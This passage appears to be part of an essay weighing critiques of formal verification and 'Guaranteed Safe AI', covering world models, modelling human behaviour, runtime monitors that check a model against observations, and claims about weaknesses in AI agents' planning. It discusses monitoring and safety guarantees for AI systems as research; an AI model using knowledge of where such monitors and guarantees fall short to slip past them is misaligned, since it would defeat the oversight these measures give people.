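*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world. It favours putting the effort directly into working out what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* also doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. People are the hardest part to model. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a description of human psychology broad enough to be sure of containing the truth.

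Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this and reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. That helps with doubts the modeller has thought of, but not with a hypothesis the modeller has missed. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. People might still be unable to write or check such a model. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets others examine them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but a proof based on it should be trusted only as far as the evidence for the model allows.

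For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. This can work for simple properties. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within a second, travelling half a metre as it brakes. A person walking at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time. If the robot brakes whenever anyone is within 2.5 metres, it will stop before they touch, whatever the person intends. The proof assumes only that the sensors and brakes work and that nobody runs. But in a narrow corridor the robot would stop for every porter, which is the freezing robot problem again.

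Ammann's programme includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. They check the assumption that the model matches the world, which the guarantee depends on and no proof inside the model can establish. In another comment on the same post, a reader calls it pointless to monitor a system that already has a guarantee, but that would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

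### Are prediction and planning the weak point?

In September 2026, Sifakis called predictive models and planning the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents. Sifakis argues that a plan for a changing world has to branch, and that LLM planners can plan only in static environments because they produce fixed sequences of actions.

That claim is too strong for current agents. The leading models solve nearly all of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which the customer also acts. Agents also sustain long projects. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, which would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

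The argument is stronger where much of the state is hidden, which is where agents' failures clustered in OSWorld 2.0. Rebuilding software is easier in this respect because an agent can run the program and see whether it works.

Sifakis also calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps completes the task only 35% of the time if it never repairs a mistake. If it notices every failure and retries that step once, it completes the task 90% of the time. If half of the failures are silent and the agent doesn't retry them, it completes the task 57% of the time. A builder can test how an agent handles silent failures by making some steps fail without an error message and counting how often the agent checks whether they worked.
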